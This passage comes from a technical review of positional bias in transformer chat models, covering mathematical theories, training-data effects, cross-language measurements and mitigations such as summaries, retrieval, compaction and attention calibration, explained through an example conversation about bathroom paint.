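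Wu and colleagues tested the theory on small networks that were given eight labelled items and had to label a ninth from the same class as one of the eight. When the matching item was equally likely to be in any position during training, deeper networks favoured earlier positions more, whichever positional encoding they used. ALiBi counteracted this bias more than rotary encoding did, as the theory predicts.

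The U-shape appeared only when the matching item had always been first or last in training, and only in networks with position encoding. Without position encoding, a network with a causal mask learned to favour the first position but not the last. In these experiments, the design produced primacy, but the U-shape also required biased training data, so an explanation based on architecture alone may be incomplete.

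### Herasimchyk and colleagues: how much each layer mixes

Real models don't collapse onto the first token, and Wu and colleagues left this as an open problem. Herasimchyk and colleagues solved it in February 2026 by adding the residual connection to the theory, as in the matrix (1 − λ)I + λM. They let λ differ between layers and proved that the outcome depends on the sum of the λ values. If the sum stays finite as layers are added, later tokens keep some influence. If it grows without limit, as it does for any constant λ above zero, everything still collapses onto token 1.

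Three effects have been proved for transformers of finite depth. The causal mask shifts influence towards the beginning of the input, while a stronger residual connection and a positional encoding that favours nearby tokens each shift it towards the end. The proofs assume that a later token's attention is never distributed further towards the beginning than an earlier token's. This was very nearly true in the models examined when attention was averaged over many texts.

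To apply the theory, they measured λ in each layer from the sizes of three quantities, the vectors going in, the output of attention, and the sum of the two:

λ = (‖sum‖ + ‖attention‖ − ‖input‖) / (2‖sum‖)

They then predicted how influence would be distributed over 256 tokens of ordinary text from three collections, for ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. For comparison, they measured each token's actual influence using gradients, which show how strongly a tiny change in that token's vector would alter the probability of the model's next word.

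The prediction had an average error of 0.09, measured as the average distance, as a share of the input's length, that influence would have to move to turn the predicted curve into the measured one. Ignoring the residual connection raised the error to 0.62, and fixing λ at one half raised it to 0.60. Blanking out tokens instead of using gradients gave similar results, and the ranking held for texts of 2,048 tokens.

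To test the theory beyond fitting existing curves, Herasimchyk and colleagues reduced or increased the output of every attention layer by 20% in six models. The theory predicted the direction of the change at both ends in all 24 comparisons, although four of the changes were too small to distinguish from zero. Its predictions of size were less accurate. In BLOOM-7B, it predicted that weaker attention would raise the influence of the last 26 tokens by 8.4 percentage points, but the actual rise was 2.3.

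These are the best results any of the four theories has on trained models, with two reservations. First, for models with rotary encoding, the predictions use attention patterns and value vectors averaged from the trained model, so they include some of what the model learned. Second, the nearest words in ordinary text are usually the most useful for predicting the next one, so a measured peak at the end may partly reflect relevance. Unlike the reordering test, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of relevance from that of position.

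### Chowdhury: a U-shape before training

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, objects that measuring λ in trained models makes the argument partly circular, and studies untrained models instead. Their weights are random, so queries and keys are unrelated, all scores are close to zero, and attention is nearly even. Rotating random vectors doesn't change this, so rotary encoding should make no difference. The three-token matrix is therefore a fair description of an untrained model.

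For long inputs, Chowdhury derives the influence of a token at relative position *x*, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end, in a model with H layers:

ρ(x) = Σᵣ C(H, r) λʳ (1 − λ)ᴴ⁻ʳ (ln 1/x)ʳ⁻¹ / (r − 1)!

The sum runs from r = 1 to H, the number of layers in which the information passes through attention, with the residual connection carrying it through the rest. The last token also keeps (1 − λ)ᴴ of its own content. For 24 layers and λ = 0.05, the formula gives:

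| Position in the input | Influence per token, relative to an even spread |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8 |
| 14% (turn 9 of the bathroom conversation) | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.39 |
| Very last token | 29% of all influence |

By this calculation, a remark in turn 9 has more influence than one in turn 55. Influence is lowest just before the end, not in the middle.

Chowdhury compared the formula with an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model on inputs of 2,048 tokens. The measured curve had the predicted shape, with a distance of 0.02 between the two on the same kind of scale as above, and removing rotary encoding barely changed it. Two untrained GPT-2 models, which use a different encoding, gave similar curves. The paper also reports a rank correlation of 0.99, but almost any curve that falls steadily until the last token would score highly.

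The claims about training are less secure. Chowdhury trained the Qwen2 model for 100 steps, and the valley became deeper relative to the last token, but those steps covered only about 200,000 tokens of text, a tiny fraction of normal training. The fully trained version of the same model is a more useful comparison. Its strongest position had about 1,000 times the influence of its weakest, up from about 100 times before training, and the peak at the last token had spread over the final 10% to 15% of the input. In this model, at least, training produced the broad recency bias that would help a whole message.

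The trained model also had sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents, and Chowdhury describes smaller U-shapes between them. If the markers between chat messages have the same effect, a fact's position within its message could matter as well as the message's position in the conversation. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Chowdhury describes the middle as a "dead zone" where influence shrinks with the factorial of the depth. This holds for attention without residual connections, where the factor for 24 layers would be about 4 × 10⁻²³. The measured difference in the untrained model was only about a hundredfold, because residual connections carry information past most of the mixing.

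### Huan and Yuan: conditions for a U-shape

In July 2026, Huan and Yuan reached a more cautious conclusion with more general mathematics in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*. They treat the layers as a continuous flow and trace the output's sensitivity backwards through it to each input position (the "adjoint" of the title). Unlike the earlier theories, their model includes the feed-forward step that processes each token after attention, and it covers how influence changes during training.

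They prove that neither the mask nor the residual connection forces a U-shape by itself. Primacy requires that contributions from an early token don't cancel out across its many routes, as they can when their signs differ. The matrices above can't represent such cancellation because they only add positive shares. Recency requires that the output already depends mainly on the last positions and that the layers preserve this dependence. A U-shape follows if both effects outweigh all the influence that reaches the middle.

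Huan and Yuan give testable sufficient conditions for this, but they haven't yet tested them in a real model. Their simulations use 48 positions, even attention and a built-in emphasis on the last token. On a scale where an even spread would give 1 everywhere, the average influence was 3.2 near the beginning, 0.14 in the middle and 1.3 near the end. In one run they evened out a related measure, how visible a change at each position remains in the last token's vector over the layers. Influence then became 2.8, 0.67 and 0.18, so the end had the least. A model can therefore look even on one measure of influence but uneven on another.

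### Is the bias inevitable?

Chowdhury calls the "lost in the middle" effect a "structural inevitability" of deep models that generate text from left to right, but says it is not insurmountable. The evidence supports the view that models start training with a bias toward the ends of their input, but it doesn't establish that a trained model must answer worse when the relevant information is in the middle.

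Attention that depends on content can reverse the curve. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token example in which token 3 directs 98% of its attention to token 2, and token 2 directs 99% to itself. After the same two layers as before, with λ at one half, token 3's representation comes about 1% from token 1, 73% from token 2 and 26% from itself. If token 2 is "lime plaster" and the question about paint causes some head to attend to it, the middle token has the most influence. The example satisfies all the assumptions behind the three drifts, so those assumptions don't imply a U-shape either.

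Accuracy doesn't always follow a U-shaped curve. The largest recent models score almost equally well wherever the answer appears in a short prompt. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested models on questions about images, giving them retrieved passages and moving only the one that held the answer. Models did best when that passage came first, and in five of six model-dataset combinations, accuracy didn't recover at the end. That would fit a residual peak confined to the last token, but *HELMET* found the best results near the end of long inputs, so no single curve fits both results.

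A message's position can also change its influence on the model without changing the model's accuracy. Suppose the plaster message raises the score of "limewash" relative to "acrylic" by 6 points when it is near the end and by 3 when it is in the middle. If "acrylic" starts 2 points ahead, the model recommends limewash in both cases, and an accuracy test shows no position bias. If fifty turns about wipeable surfaces have put "acrylic" 4 points ahead, the model correctly recommends limewash only when the message is near the end. Uneven influence could therefore go undetected in easy tests but appear in confusing ones, which would match the pattern in recent measurements. This link is plausible, but work on the four theories has not tested it.

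Chowdhury suggests that the bias also persists because the middle of the input receives weaker corrections during training, so the model learns to use it more slowly. But a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a head that learns to match paint with plaster from examples near the end can also match them in the middle, unless the positional encoding prevents it.

### Predictions for long histories

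The theories differ on how the influence of turn 9 should change as the conversation grows. In Chowdhury's formula, only relative position matters. If the history doubles in length and turn 9 stays 14% of the way through, each of its tokens has half its former influence, as does every other token except the last. With a distance penalty, Wu and colleagues' formula puts the greatest influence a fixed number of tokens from the end, so the favoured region is proportionally closer to the end in a longer history. The earlier test plan, which uses two history lengths, would help distinguish between these predictions.

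| Theory | Expectation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Deeper models lean more towards the beginning | With balanced training data, depth makes no difference |
| Herasimchyk and colleagues | More attention relative to the residual connection means more primacy | Changing that ratio shifts influence but leaves accuracy by position unchanged |
| Chowdhury | Normal training leaves the valley in place | Ordinary training alone removes it in larger models |
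| Huan and Yuan | The shape depends on the model and the task | Measured influence doesn't predict accuracy at any position |

Designs that remove the reason for a sink offer another way to test whether sinks cause the accuracy curve. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes a gate that lets a head output nothing, so unused attention weight no longer has to go to a sink. If a model with such gates has the same accuracy curve as a similar model without them, sinks do not cause the curve.

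These theories still need testing at the length of a real conversation. The longest inputs in the four studies had 2,048 tokens, about a fifth of the length of the bathroom conversation. The most useful experiment would be to run the test plan for the plaster message on an open model and record both the message's influence and the share of correct replies at each point. If the share falls where influence falls, the design probably contributes to the failure. If influence varies tenfold while the replies stay equally good, the theories describe a real property of transformers that has little to do with the failure in the bathroom conversation.

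## How training shapes the preference

A model trained to predict text can learn to prefer certain positions because doing so improves its predictions. Suppose a reply depends on one of two earlier messages, and in the training data it is the later one nine times out of ten. A model that can't tell from the wording which message matters does best by favoring the later one. If it gives the later message a probability of 90%, its average loss on that choice is 0.33, compared with 0.69 if it treats the two equally.

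A learned preference for later messages matters less when the wording clearly points to the relevant message. If position favours the later message by 9 to 1 and the wording favours the earlier one by 3 to 1, the later message is still the better guess, by 3 to 1. If the wording favours the earlier message by 100 to 1, the earlier message is the better guess, by about 11 to 1. The preference would therefore mostly cause errors when the relevant message is hard to recognise, like a remark about lime plaster in a conversation that ends with a question about paint.

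### Answers only in the first sentence

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, tested how far a model will take such a shortcut. They used SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages in which the answer is always a phrase from the passage. From its 87,599 training questions they kept only the 28,263 with the answer in the first sentence. They trained three models on these questions, then tested them on ordinary ones. The table gives F1, the word-overlap score:

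| Model | Answer in the first sentence | Answer in a later sentence | All questions, after training on a random sample of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 72.9 | 4.3 | 70.5 |
| BERT | 85.8 | 12.1 | 85.1 |
| XLNet | 87.2 | 16.8 | 88.3 |

The models had learned to look for answers almost only in the first sentence. The selected questions did not cause this bias. When Ko and colleagues shuffled the sentences of each training passage, so that the same answers appeared in many places, BERT scored 81.9 on the full test. It scored nearly as well (81.2) when they cut each training passage down to its first sentence, presumably because position then no longer helped the model choose between sentences.

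BERT models trained only on answers in the second, third or fourth sentence also did much worse on the full test, scoring 43 to 58, so the effect isn't specific to the beginning. BERT has no causal mask, so training data alone can produce a strong position bias.

Their most successful remedy was to supply the shortcut during training so that the model was less likely to learn it. They multiplied the model's probability for every word in the first sentence by e^g, with *g* learned by the model, and removed this factor at test time. BERT's score on later sentences rose from 12.1 to 79.8. The learned *g* averaged 7.42, which makes the factor about 1,700. With *g* fixed at 1, the factor is only 2.7, and the score was 18.7.

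Two things limit how far this result applies to chat assistants. These models answer by selecting a position in the passage, so a position bias directly affects their output. The skew in their training data was also total, and a moderate skew left no visible bias on this task. BERT trained on all of SQuAD, where about a third of the answers are in the first sentence, scored 88.7 on first-sentence answers and 88.6 on the others.

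*Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) extends the test to eight pretrained models of different designs, fine-tuned to find relevant documents. Before fine-tuning, the models that read in both directions slightly favoured the beginning of a document, and those that read from left to right favoured the end. After fine-tuning, the models favoured the position where the relevant passage had appeared in the training documents, so training could override the initial bias.

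### The same logic in dialogue

Conversations are much more skewed than SQuAD. In the annotated dialogues that Fan and colleagues used to test CPD, the turn just before the reply was relevant about 90% of the time. Training on such dialogues is likely to favor models that concentrate on the last turn or two.

A model could learn to use old turns only when they matter, but whether this lowers its overall loss depends on how well it recognises those cases. Suppose that consulting distant turns lowers the loss by 1 on the 5% of replies that need them, but raises it by 0.1 on the other 95% because irrelevant remarks mislead the model. Averaged over all replies, the reduction is 0.05 and the increase is 0.095, so the model does better by ignoring distant turns. If a more capable model is misled only a fifth as much, the increase falls to 0.019 and consulting distant turns lowers the overall loss.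 The same training data can therefore produce a strong bias towards recent turns in a less capable model but hardly any in a more capable one.

This account predicts a preference for recent text. It doesn't explain why a model would also favour the beginning of a conversation, unless the beginning is unusually informative, for instance because it contains the developer's instructions.

### Training models to remember lists

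Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, investigated both ends of the curve with tasks borrowed from research on human memory. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns:

| Training task | What the model must recall | Result |
|---|---|---|
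| Free recall | The whole list, in any order | Almost perfect accuracy, with recall starting at the beginning |
| Running span | The last one to seven items | Recency |
| Both together | The last few items and the whole list | A U-shape in the GPT-2 models |

The preference for recent items matches what the running-span task rewards. The number of items to recall varied at random from one to seven, so the last item was always needed, the seventh from the end was needed only one time in seven, and earlier items were never needed.

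The primacy effect is more surprising because no task required recalling the beginning more often than the middle. Salvatore and colleagues think it arises because the model has to recall the whole list and also processes it from left to right. To test this, they trained two other kinds of network on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and updates a running memory, was most accurate near the beginning and usually started its recall there. T5, which reads its whole input in both directions before writing, was about equally accurate at every position and about equally likely to start anywhere. This supports their explanation, but the two networks differ in many other ways.

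In the trained models, disrupting every layer that had a strong attention sink on the first token made free recall worse, most of all for the first item, but didn't significantly change running span. On the combined task, the GPT-2 models lost their U-shape. Disrupting attention to other positions harmed recall only locally. In these small models, the sink therefore seems to support recall of the whole list, including its beginning.

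The U-shape may also come from the order of answers in the combined task, where the model had to give the last few items before it listed everything. If it wrote both answers in one sequence, those items were already in its output when it began the full list, which would make them easier to include. A further experiment avoids most of this problem. The models saw a list of symbols, then a short extract from it, and had to supply the symbols that came next. When some extracts came from anywhere in the list and others mainly from near the end, the GPT-2 models again showed a clear U-shape, and Llama showed a much smaller one.

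Salvatore and colleagues describe the pattern as an optimal adaptation to training demands, but that is true only for a model of limited ability. The combined task also rewarded recalling the middle of the list, and Llama recalled nearly all the items, although it tended to start at the beginning or the end. The dip in the GPT-2 models looks more like a compromise that is unnecessary in a more capable model.

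### How far the comparison with human memory goes

People also tend to remember the first and last items of a list best, which psychologists call the serial-position effect. Liu and colleagues noted this resemblance when they described the lost-in-the-middle pattern. They called the resemblance perhaps surprising, since attention can in principle reach every token equally well.

Guo and Vosoughi (2024), in *Serial Position Effects of Large Language Models*, looked for similar effects across 13 models and eight tasks. In five tasks, the model chose a label for a text from a shuffled list, such as the topic of a bank customer's question. Because the order was random, a model without position bias should pick from each third of the list about 33% of the time. They counted a result as primacy if the first third received more than 40% of the choices, and as recency if the last third did. In the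 other three tasks, the model summarized several news articles, and they measured how closely the summary resembled each article.

Primacy appeared in 73 of the 104 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 showed no effect in any of the labelling tasks, but it did show one in the summaries. Three models based on Llama 2 favoured the middle of the list when labelling emotions, a pattern that researchers don't commonly report in people. Guo and Vosoughi suspect that pretraining caused it, though they didn't test this.

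A pretrained T5 with 3 billion parameters showed primacy in all eight tasks, which doesn't fit the explanation based on reading from left to right. The T5 that Salvatore and colleagues trained from scratch showed none. The two models have essentially the same design, so the pretrained one may have learned its preference from data. It may also have been poor at the tasks and just copied labels from the top of the list. The two results don't directly conflict, because choosing a label is a different task from recalling one.

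One common explanation for the primacy effect in people is that they silently rehearse the first items while they hear the rest. A language model does not need to rehearse words that are still in its input, so its resemblance to people is weak evidence about what causes its bias.

Training can also change one end of the curve without changing the other. Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, gave lists of 20 facts to the Pythia models, a family of open models in many sizes. All of them showed primacy, but only some showed recency, and recency differed between two released versions of the same models. Janik concludes that recency is more sensitive than primacy to the details of training.

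### Different models, different languages

If architecture alone determined the bias, models with similar designs should have similar curves. Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025), in *Position of Uncertainty*, compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct, which both use a causal mask and rotary encoding. They asked 2,000 questions in each of five languages and placed the one relevant text first, in the middle or last among several random ones. These are the accuracies in percent:

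| Language | Qwen: first, middle, last | Llama: first, middle, last |
|---|---|---|
| English | 95.2, 94.5, 95.6 | 95.1, 94.6, 93.0 |
| Russian | 93.4, 94.4, 93.9 | 90.6, 88.8, 86.6 |
| German | 64.4, 62.8, 64.9 | 71.9, 66.8, 64.6 |
| Hindi | 61.9, 60.9, 64.3 | 72.9, 67.6, 64.4 |
| Vietnamese | 71.3, 70.7, 70.0 | 73.7, 70.7, 65.6 |

In every language, Llama was most accurate when the relevant text came first, by 2 to 9 points over when it came last. Qwen's accuracy in this table varies little with position, and the last place is best in only three languages. Menschikov and colleagues conclude that Qwen favours late positions, but they use averages that include two other conditions, in which the prompt gave every text a relevance score. In one of these, all the scores were zero and the prompt instructed the model to decline if no text was relevant enough. Llama's accuracy in Hindi then fell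 as low as 3.8%, perhaps mostly because it followed the instruction.

The models' uncertainty, measured as the logarithm of the perplexity each assigned to its own reply, didn't consistently rise when the relevant text was in positions where accuracy was lower. For Llama in German, average accuracy fell from 62.8% with the text in the first position to 52.2% with it in the last, and uncertainty also fell slightly, from 0.218 to 0.199. In Vietnamese, accuracy fell by a similar amount, but uncertainty rose from 0.278 to 0.303. These averages also include the all-zero condition, where a confident refusal counted as an error. Still, an assistant that overlooks turn 9 won't necessarily be or sound less sure when it answers the homeowner about acrylic.

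A single model can also have different biases in different languages, which is harder to explain by architecture. Li and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions and moved the correct option from A to D. GPT-5.2 had a position gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Qwen3-32B had gaps of 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic. Each model uses the same layers and attention mask in every language. Translation changes the number of tokens, but the options are short, so differences in training are the more likely cause.

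Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. When Li and colleagues put five solved questions before the real one, Qwen3-1.7B's gap rose from 15.3 to 56.9 points and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 1.6 to 10.1. They suggest that the correct answer letters in the examples may have been unevenly distributed. But the same examples reduced Qwen3-32B's gap.

### What chat tuning adds

Developers usually turn a model pretrained on general text into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, followed by preference tuning, which rewards the replies that people prefer. There is little direct evidence of how these stages affect position bias. Liu and colleagues compared one open model, MPT-30B, before and after instruction tuning and found a U-shaped curve both times, so tuning didn't create the pattern in that model.

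Tuning can strengthen biases other than position bias. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested whether misleading cues, such as a user's stated opinion, made models abandon answers they knew. In one family of models, this happened in 5.3% of cases before supervised fine-tuning and 57.7% after.

For conversations, the most relevant change concerns who said something. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, wrote short dialogues in which the user and the assistant contradict each other, for example by giving different colours for the same cup. They then asked 52 models for the colour and calculated

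bias = (N_user − N_assistant) / (N_user + N_assistant)

where each N counts the answers that agree with that speaker. The score runs from −1 (always the assistant) to 1 (always the user). The user had the last word on the cup in half of the dialogues and the assistant in the other half, so a preference for the later statement cancels out.

Base models scored close to zero, while most instruction-tuned models favoured the user. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored close to 0.8, meaning they agreed with the user in about nine answers out of ten. Claude 4 and GPT-5 models showed little or no bias, as did reasoning models in general. Pan and colleagues then fine-tuned two open models. Training on human preferences strengthened the models' preference for the user, and training on written-out reasoning weakened it. Training directly on such dialogues could shift the preference in either direction, and the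 shift carried over to longer debates.

A model can score zero and still depend on position. One that always gave the most recent colour would score exactly zero, because each speaker had the last word equally often. Pan and colleagues found that two reasoning models mostly reasoned this way. This strategy is sensible when colours can change, but it relies entirely on recency.

In a live chat, the message before a reply normally comes from the user, so a preference for the user's words can look like recency bias. If an assistant drops its own advice about acrylic as soon as the homeowner objects, it may be favoring either the latest message or the user. A tester can separate these explanations by presenting the same two statements in both orders and swapping the speakers. The dialogues had at most five turns, so it is unknown whether a preference for the user would help an assistant recover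 a remark from fifty turns ago.

### Architecture, data or both

The U-shape that Chowdhury found in untrained models suggests that architecture contributes to the preference. The broad shape remained after pretraining in Qwen2 and in two sizes of GPT-2. On this view, training doesn't fully remove a bias that was already there. The primacy in the list experiments is consistent with this, since the training task gave no reason to favour the beginning.

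The opposing view is that a model learns whatever preference its training data favor. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) argues that primacy in transformers must come from the data or the task, because a transformer gets order information only from its position encoding. However, the causal mask also provides order information. The paper found primacy in state-space models, the family that includes Mamba, after training them on an artificial memory task, so primacy can arise without human text. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) found both primacy and recency in Mamba itself, and weakened the primacy by disrupting certain channels of the model's memory. Neither effect, therefore, requires attention.

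The evidence best supports a combination of training data and model design. Ko and colleagues and the study of retrievers show that sufficiently skewed data can move the preferred position almost anywhere, even against a model's initial preference. When the data reward all positions equally, the design seems to influence which items a limited model handles best. Recency depends more clearly on training, while primacy also appears when training doesn't reward it. How much data and design each contribute in a current chat model is unknown.

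Three experiments could separate them:

| Experiment | Expected if architecture dominates | Expected if data dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one model from initialisation through pretraining and chat tuning | The curve keeps its shape | The curve changes when the data change |
| Train identical models with the evidence early, in the middle, late or evenly spread | The ends stay strongest in every model | The peak moves with the evidence |
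| Train models with and without a causal mask on the same data | The curves differ | The curves are alike |

Researchers have done versions of the last two, but only on small models or narrow tasks. The first needs more than one measure, because an untrained model can't answer questions. A tester could measure influence at every stage, and add the treatment effect of the plaster message in several places from the end of pretraining onwards.

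## Reducing the bias without retraining

A user can't retrain a chat assistant but can change the text it receives. The application's developer can decide which parts of the history reach the model, and anyone who runs an open model can change how it computes attention. Each option requires more access than the one before, but more access doesn't always reduce the bias further.

### Changing only the text

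The simplest remedy is to repeat the fact next to the request, as in "My walls are old lime plaster. Which paint should I buy?" This puts a copy of the fact a few tokens from the end of the input, instead of about 8,300. In sharded conversations, a recap of everything the user had said recovered about half of the lost performance, though position explains only part of that gain.

Users have to know which facts matter in order to repeat them, and a homeowner who knows that lime plaster rules out acrylic has little need to ask for advice. Repeating some facts can also make others seem less important. If the homeowner repeats that the walls are lime plaster but doesn't repeat a point from turn 50, that they dislike strong smells, the assistant may recommend a breathable paint with a strong smell. When repetition fails, the reply typically fits every repeated fact but conflicts with one that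 the user left out.

A developer can put the question both above and below the history. Byerly and Khashabi (2024), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, tried this with questions about 10 to 30 documents. Accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points when the answer was near the beginning, but the gain shrank when the prompt was longer or the answer came later.

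A user who doesn't know which messages matter can still ask the assistant to quote the relevant ones before it answers. Quoting a fact brings it closer to the answer and also lets the question affect how the model represents it. Because of the causal mask, the paint question can't affect the vectors for "lime plaster" in turn 9, but it can affect those for a copy that the model writes after the question.

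Even finding the right message can depend on its position. Byerly and Khashabi also asked models only to identify the document that contained the answer. With 30 documents, accuracy fell by about 40% when that document was in the last third of the prompt. Identifying a document may be harder than quoting from it, so it makes sense to ask for a message's words rather than its number. Quoting also helps the user notice failures. If the quotations don't mention the plaster, the homeowner can add that detail, and they can search the chat for the quoted words to check that the model didn't invent them.

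Starting a new chat with a summary of the old one, as Laban and colleagues advise, also removes the assistant's earlier mistakes. The user can ask for a list of every fact and decision so far, correct it, and paste it into the new chat. However, the new chat loses anything missing from the list, which a model with the full history might still have found. The usual signs of a missing item are questions about something the user has already explained, or generic advice early in the new chat. Switching on thinking mode takes less effort, but large position effects remained in one recent test that used it.

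### Asking several times and taking a vote

Self-consistency samples several answers and keeps the most common one. It works well on short problems, but only if the errors differ from one sample to the next. If each of nine independent answers has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 73% of the time. But if the model gets the same 60% of questions right in every sample, voting leaves accuracy at 60%. Voting lowers accuracy on questions that the model usually gets wrong. If there are two possible answers and each of nine independent samples has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only 27% of the time.

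Byerly and Khashabi tested eight models, from Qwen2.5-3B to GPT-4o, on seven long-text datasets, sampling eight answers to each question. They took the most common answer to multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o pick the best answer to open ones. Choosing among eight answers gave a significant improvement over a single answer in only 3 of 56 combinations of model and dataset, and chance alone would produce one or two. The comparison may slightly favour single answers, because the models gave those without random sampling.

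To test whether position was involved, researchers moved the answer document within the prompt. Most or all of the eight samples were more likely to be right when the document was at either end than when it was in the middle. When the models had to identify the document and it was the last of 30, all eight samples were wrong in nearly 60% of cases. Hard questions also produce repeated errors, but difficulty can't explain a change between positions when the questions stay the same. Doubling the samples to 16 improved answers by less than one point.

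### Full history, summary or retrieval

An application has to send the model some version of the history with every request. Suppose the bathroom conversation has 60 turns before the final question, and each turn and the question are 160 tokens long. The application could send everything. It could instead send only the last four turns, along with either a 400-token summary of the first 56 or the five earlier turns that best match the question.

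| Input | Tokens | What happens to turn 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 9,760 | Complete, but 52 turns before the question |
| Summary and last four turns | 1,200 | Present only if the summary kept it |
| Five retrieved turns and last four turns | 1,600 | Complete if the search found it, otherwise absent |

The summary gives the shortest input, but a model first has to read 8,960 tokens and write 400 to produce it. After that, the summary saves 8,560 tokens per reply. If all tokens count equally, there is a net saving from the second reply onward.

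A summary might reduce the message about the plaster to "renovating an older bathroom". The recommendation of acrylic would then look exactly like position bias, and only the model's input would show that the plaster detail was missing. A longer summary keeps more facts, but in PersonaMem-v3 the dip for evidence from the middle of the month remained at every memory size.

Retrieval either returns a message word for word or leaves it out entirely. A search for "paint" would probably find turn 9, because it mentions the kind of paint the walls need. If the homeowner had written only that the walls were lime plaster, a keyword search for "paint" would miss the message. When retrieval fails, the reply often uses some earlier details precisely and ignores others.

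### How current products shorten long chats

In 2026, developers often handle long chats with compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction* recommends it for chats that continue over a long period and for tasks that may exceed the context window. AWS's *Compaction* describes the same function for Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, where it starts as the input approaches the context limit. OpenAI returns a compaction item that carries the necessary context forward, so the developer can drop everything before it.

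An example in OpenAI's *Compaction* sets the compaction threshold at 200,000 tokens. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* describes software that compacts a session at 90% of the context window, or 180,000 tokens for a window of 200,000. The bathroom conversation is only about 10,000 tokens long, so compaction with these settings would not run and would neither cause nor prevent the bad recommendation.

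*Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026), a guide from Anthropic, gives context rot, the decline in recall as the input grows, as a reason to act before the window is full. The guide compares compaction with external memory and with clearing old tool results. *Compaction*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists several strategies for Inspect, the institute's software for testing AI systems. Anyone who measures position bias with such software should check whether compaction is on, because it could move or delete the evidence during the test.

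A compaction failure tends to begin suddenly. The assistant takes a detail into account up to a certain turn and never again, even though the conversation has grown only slightly.

### Compressing a dialogue into vectors

*Context-Driven Incremental Compression for Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents C-DIC, a method that replaces the text of the dialogue history with vectors that the model reads. C-DIC leaves the chat model unchanged but requires training a compressor, which took about 17 hours on one graphics processor.

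Part of their argument is about cost. If each exchange adds L tokens and the application sends the whole history every time, the input at exchange *t* has *t*L tokens. Attention compares every pair of tokens, so the total over T exchanges is

Σ (tL)² ≈ T³L²/3

If the model processes the whole history afresh at each exchange, doubling the number of exchanges multiplies the total number of attention comparisons by about eight. With key-value caching, the system stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and computes attention only for the new ones. The total for T exchanges of L tokens each is then about T²L², so doubling the number of exchanges multiplies it by four. For 31 exchanges of 320 tokens, caching reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of about 11.

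Jung and colleagues point out in an appendix that cached values take up memory, that editing an earlier message forces the system to recompute everything after it, and that caching doesn't help a model that gives too little weight to the middle of the dialogue.

C-DIC stores the conversation in slots, each meant to hold one subject. For every new message, it gives each slot a score:

score = similarity × e^(−0.05Δt)

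The similarity is between the slot's vectors and the message's, and Δt is the number of exchanges since the system last retrieved the slot. The model receives all slots that score above 0.8, or the best one if none does. After the reply, the compressor combines the new exchange with the retrieved slots. The result overwrites the best match, or goes into a new slot if no score reached 0.8.

The formula strongly favours recent subjects. Even a perfect match scores below 0.8 after five exchanges without use. If the slot about the walls had gone unused since turn 9, 26 exchanges earlier, its score could be at most 0.27, and a slot from the previous exchange would beat it with a similarity of only 0.29. The system could therefore reproduce the failure it is meant to prevent. However, removing the decay lowered accuracy on LongMemEval from 11.6% to 9.8%.

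All these tests used Llama-2-7B-chat. With the full history, the model scored 8.6% on LongMemEval. On questions about earlier parts of Multi-Session Chat dialogues, it scored 10.4% with C-DIC and 4.2% with the full history. These scores are very low, and the model's context window can hold only a small part of a LongMemEval history. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about models that can read the whole conversation.

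The evidence on speed is clearer. C-DIC took about 3.4 seconds per dialogue with up to 428 turns, almost the same as with 10. Using the full history took 7.7 seconds with 30 turns and ran out of memory with 40.

A developer can search a written summary for a word such as "lime", but can't search a set of vectors this way. The developer may first notice a failure when the assistant confidently uses an outdated fact, and would then have to remove vectors one at a time and compare the replies to trace the error.

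### Subtracting position from attention

Someone who runs an open model can change how the model processes the text without changing the text itself. Researchers have tested the following methods mostly on documents and lists, so the effect on long conversations is largely unknown.

Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, treat the attention that a document receives as a sum:

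attention = relevance + position bias + noise

One method estimates the bias by putting the same dummy document in each position and measuring how much attention it gets. Subtracting the dummy's attention from that of the real document in the same position gives the real document's relevance, up to a constant. Suppose the first document gets 9 units of attention where a dummy would get 8, and the tenth gets 5 where a dummy would get 2. The first document gets more attention, but after subtraction the tenth scores 3 and the first scores 1.

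The method then redistributes attention towards the more relevant documents, keeping the total constant. It does this only in the last 16 of the model's 32 layers, because changes to earlier layers could make the output unstable.

The sum is a rough approximation. If it were exact, two documents would keep the same ranking wherever they appeared, but they did so in only 72% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. Even so, calibration helped locate the answer. When the answer document was in the middle of 20, it was among the three with the most attention in 21% of cases before calibration and 68% after.

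Hsieh and colleagues tested two models with 7 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy in percent with 20 documents, before and after calibration:

| Model and questions | Answer first | Tenth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, real search queries | 71.9 → 66.4 | 47.3 → 56.2 | 50.7 → 51.8 |
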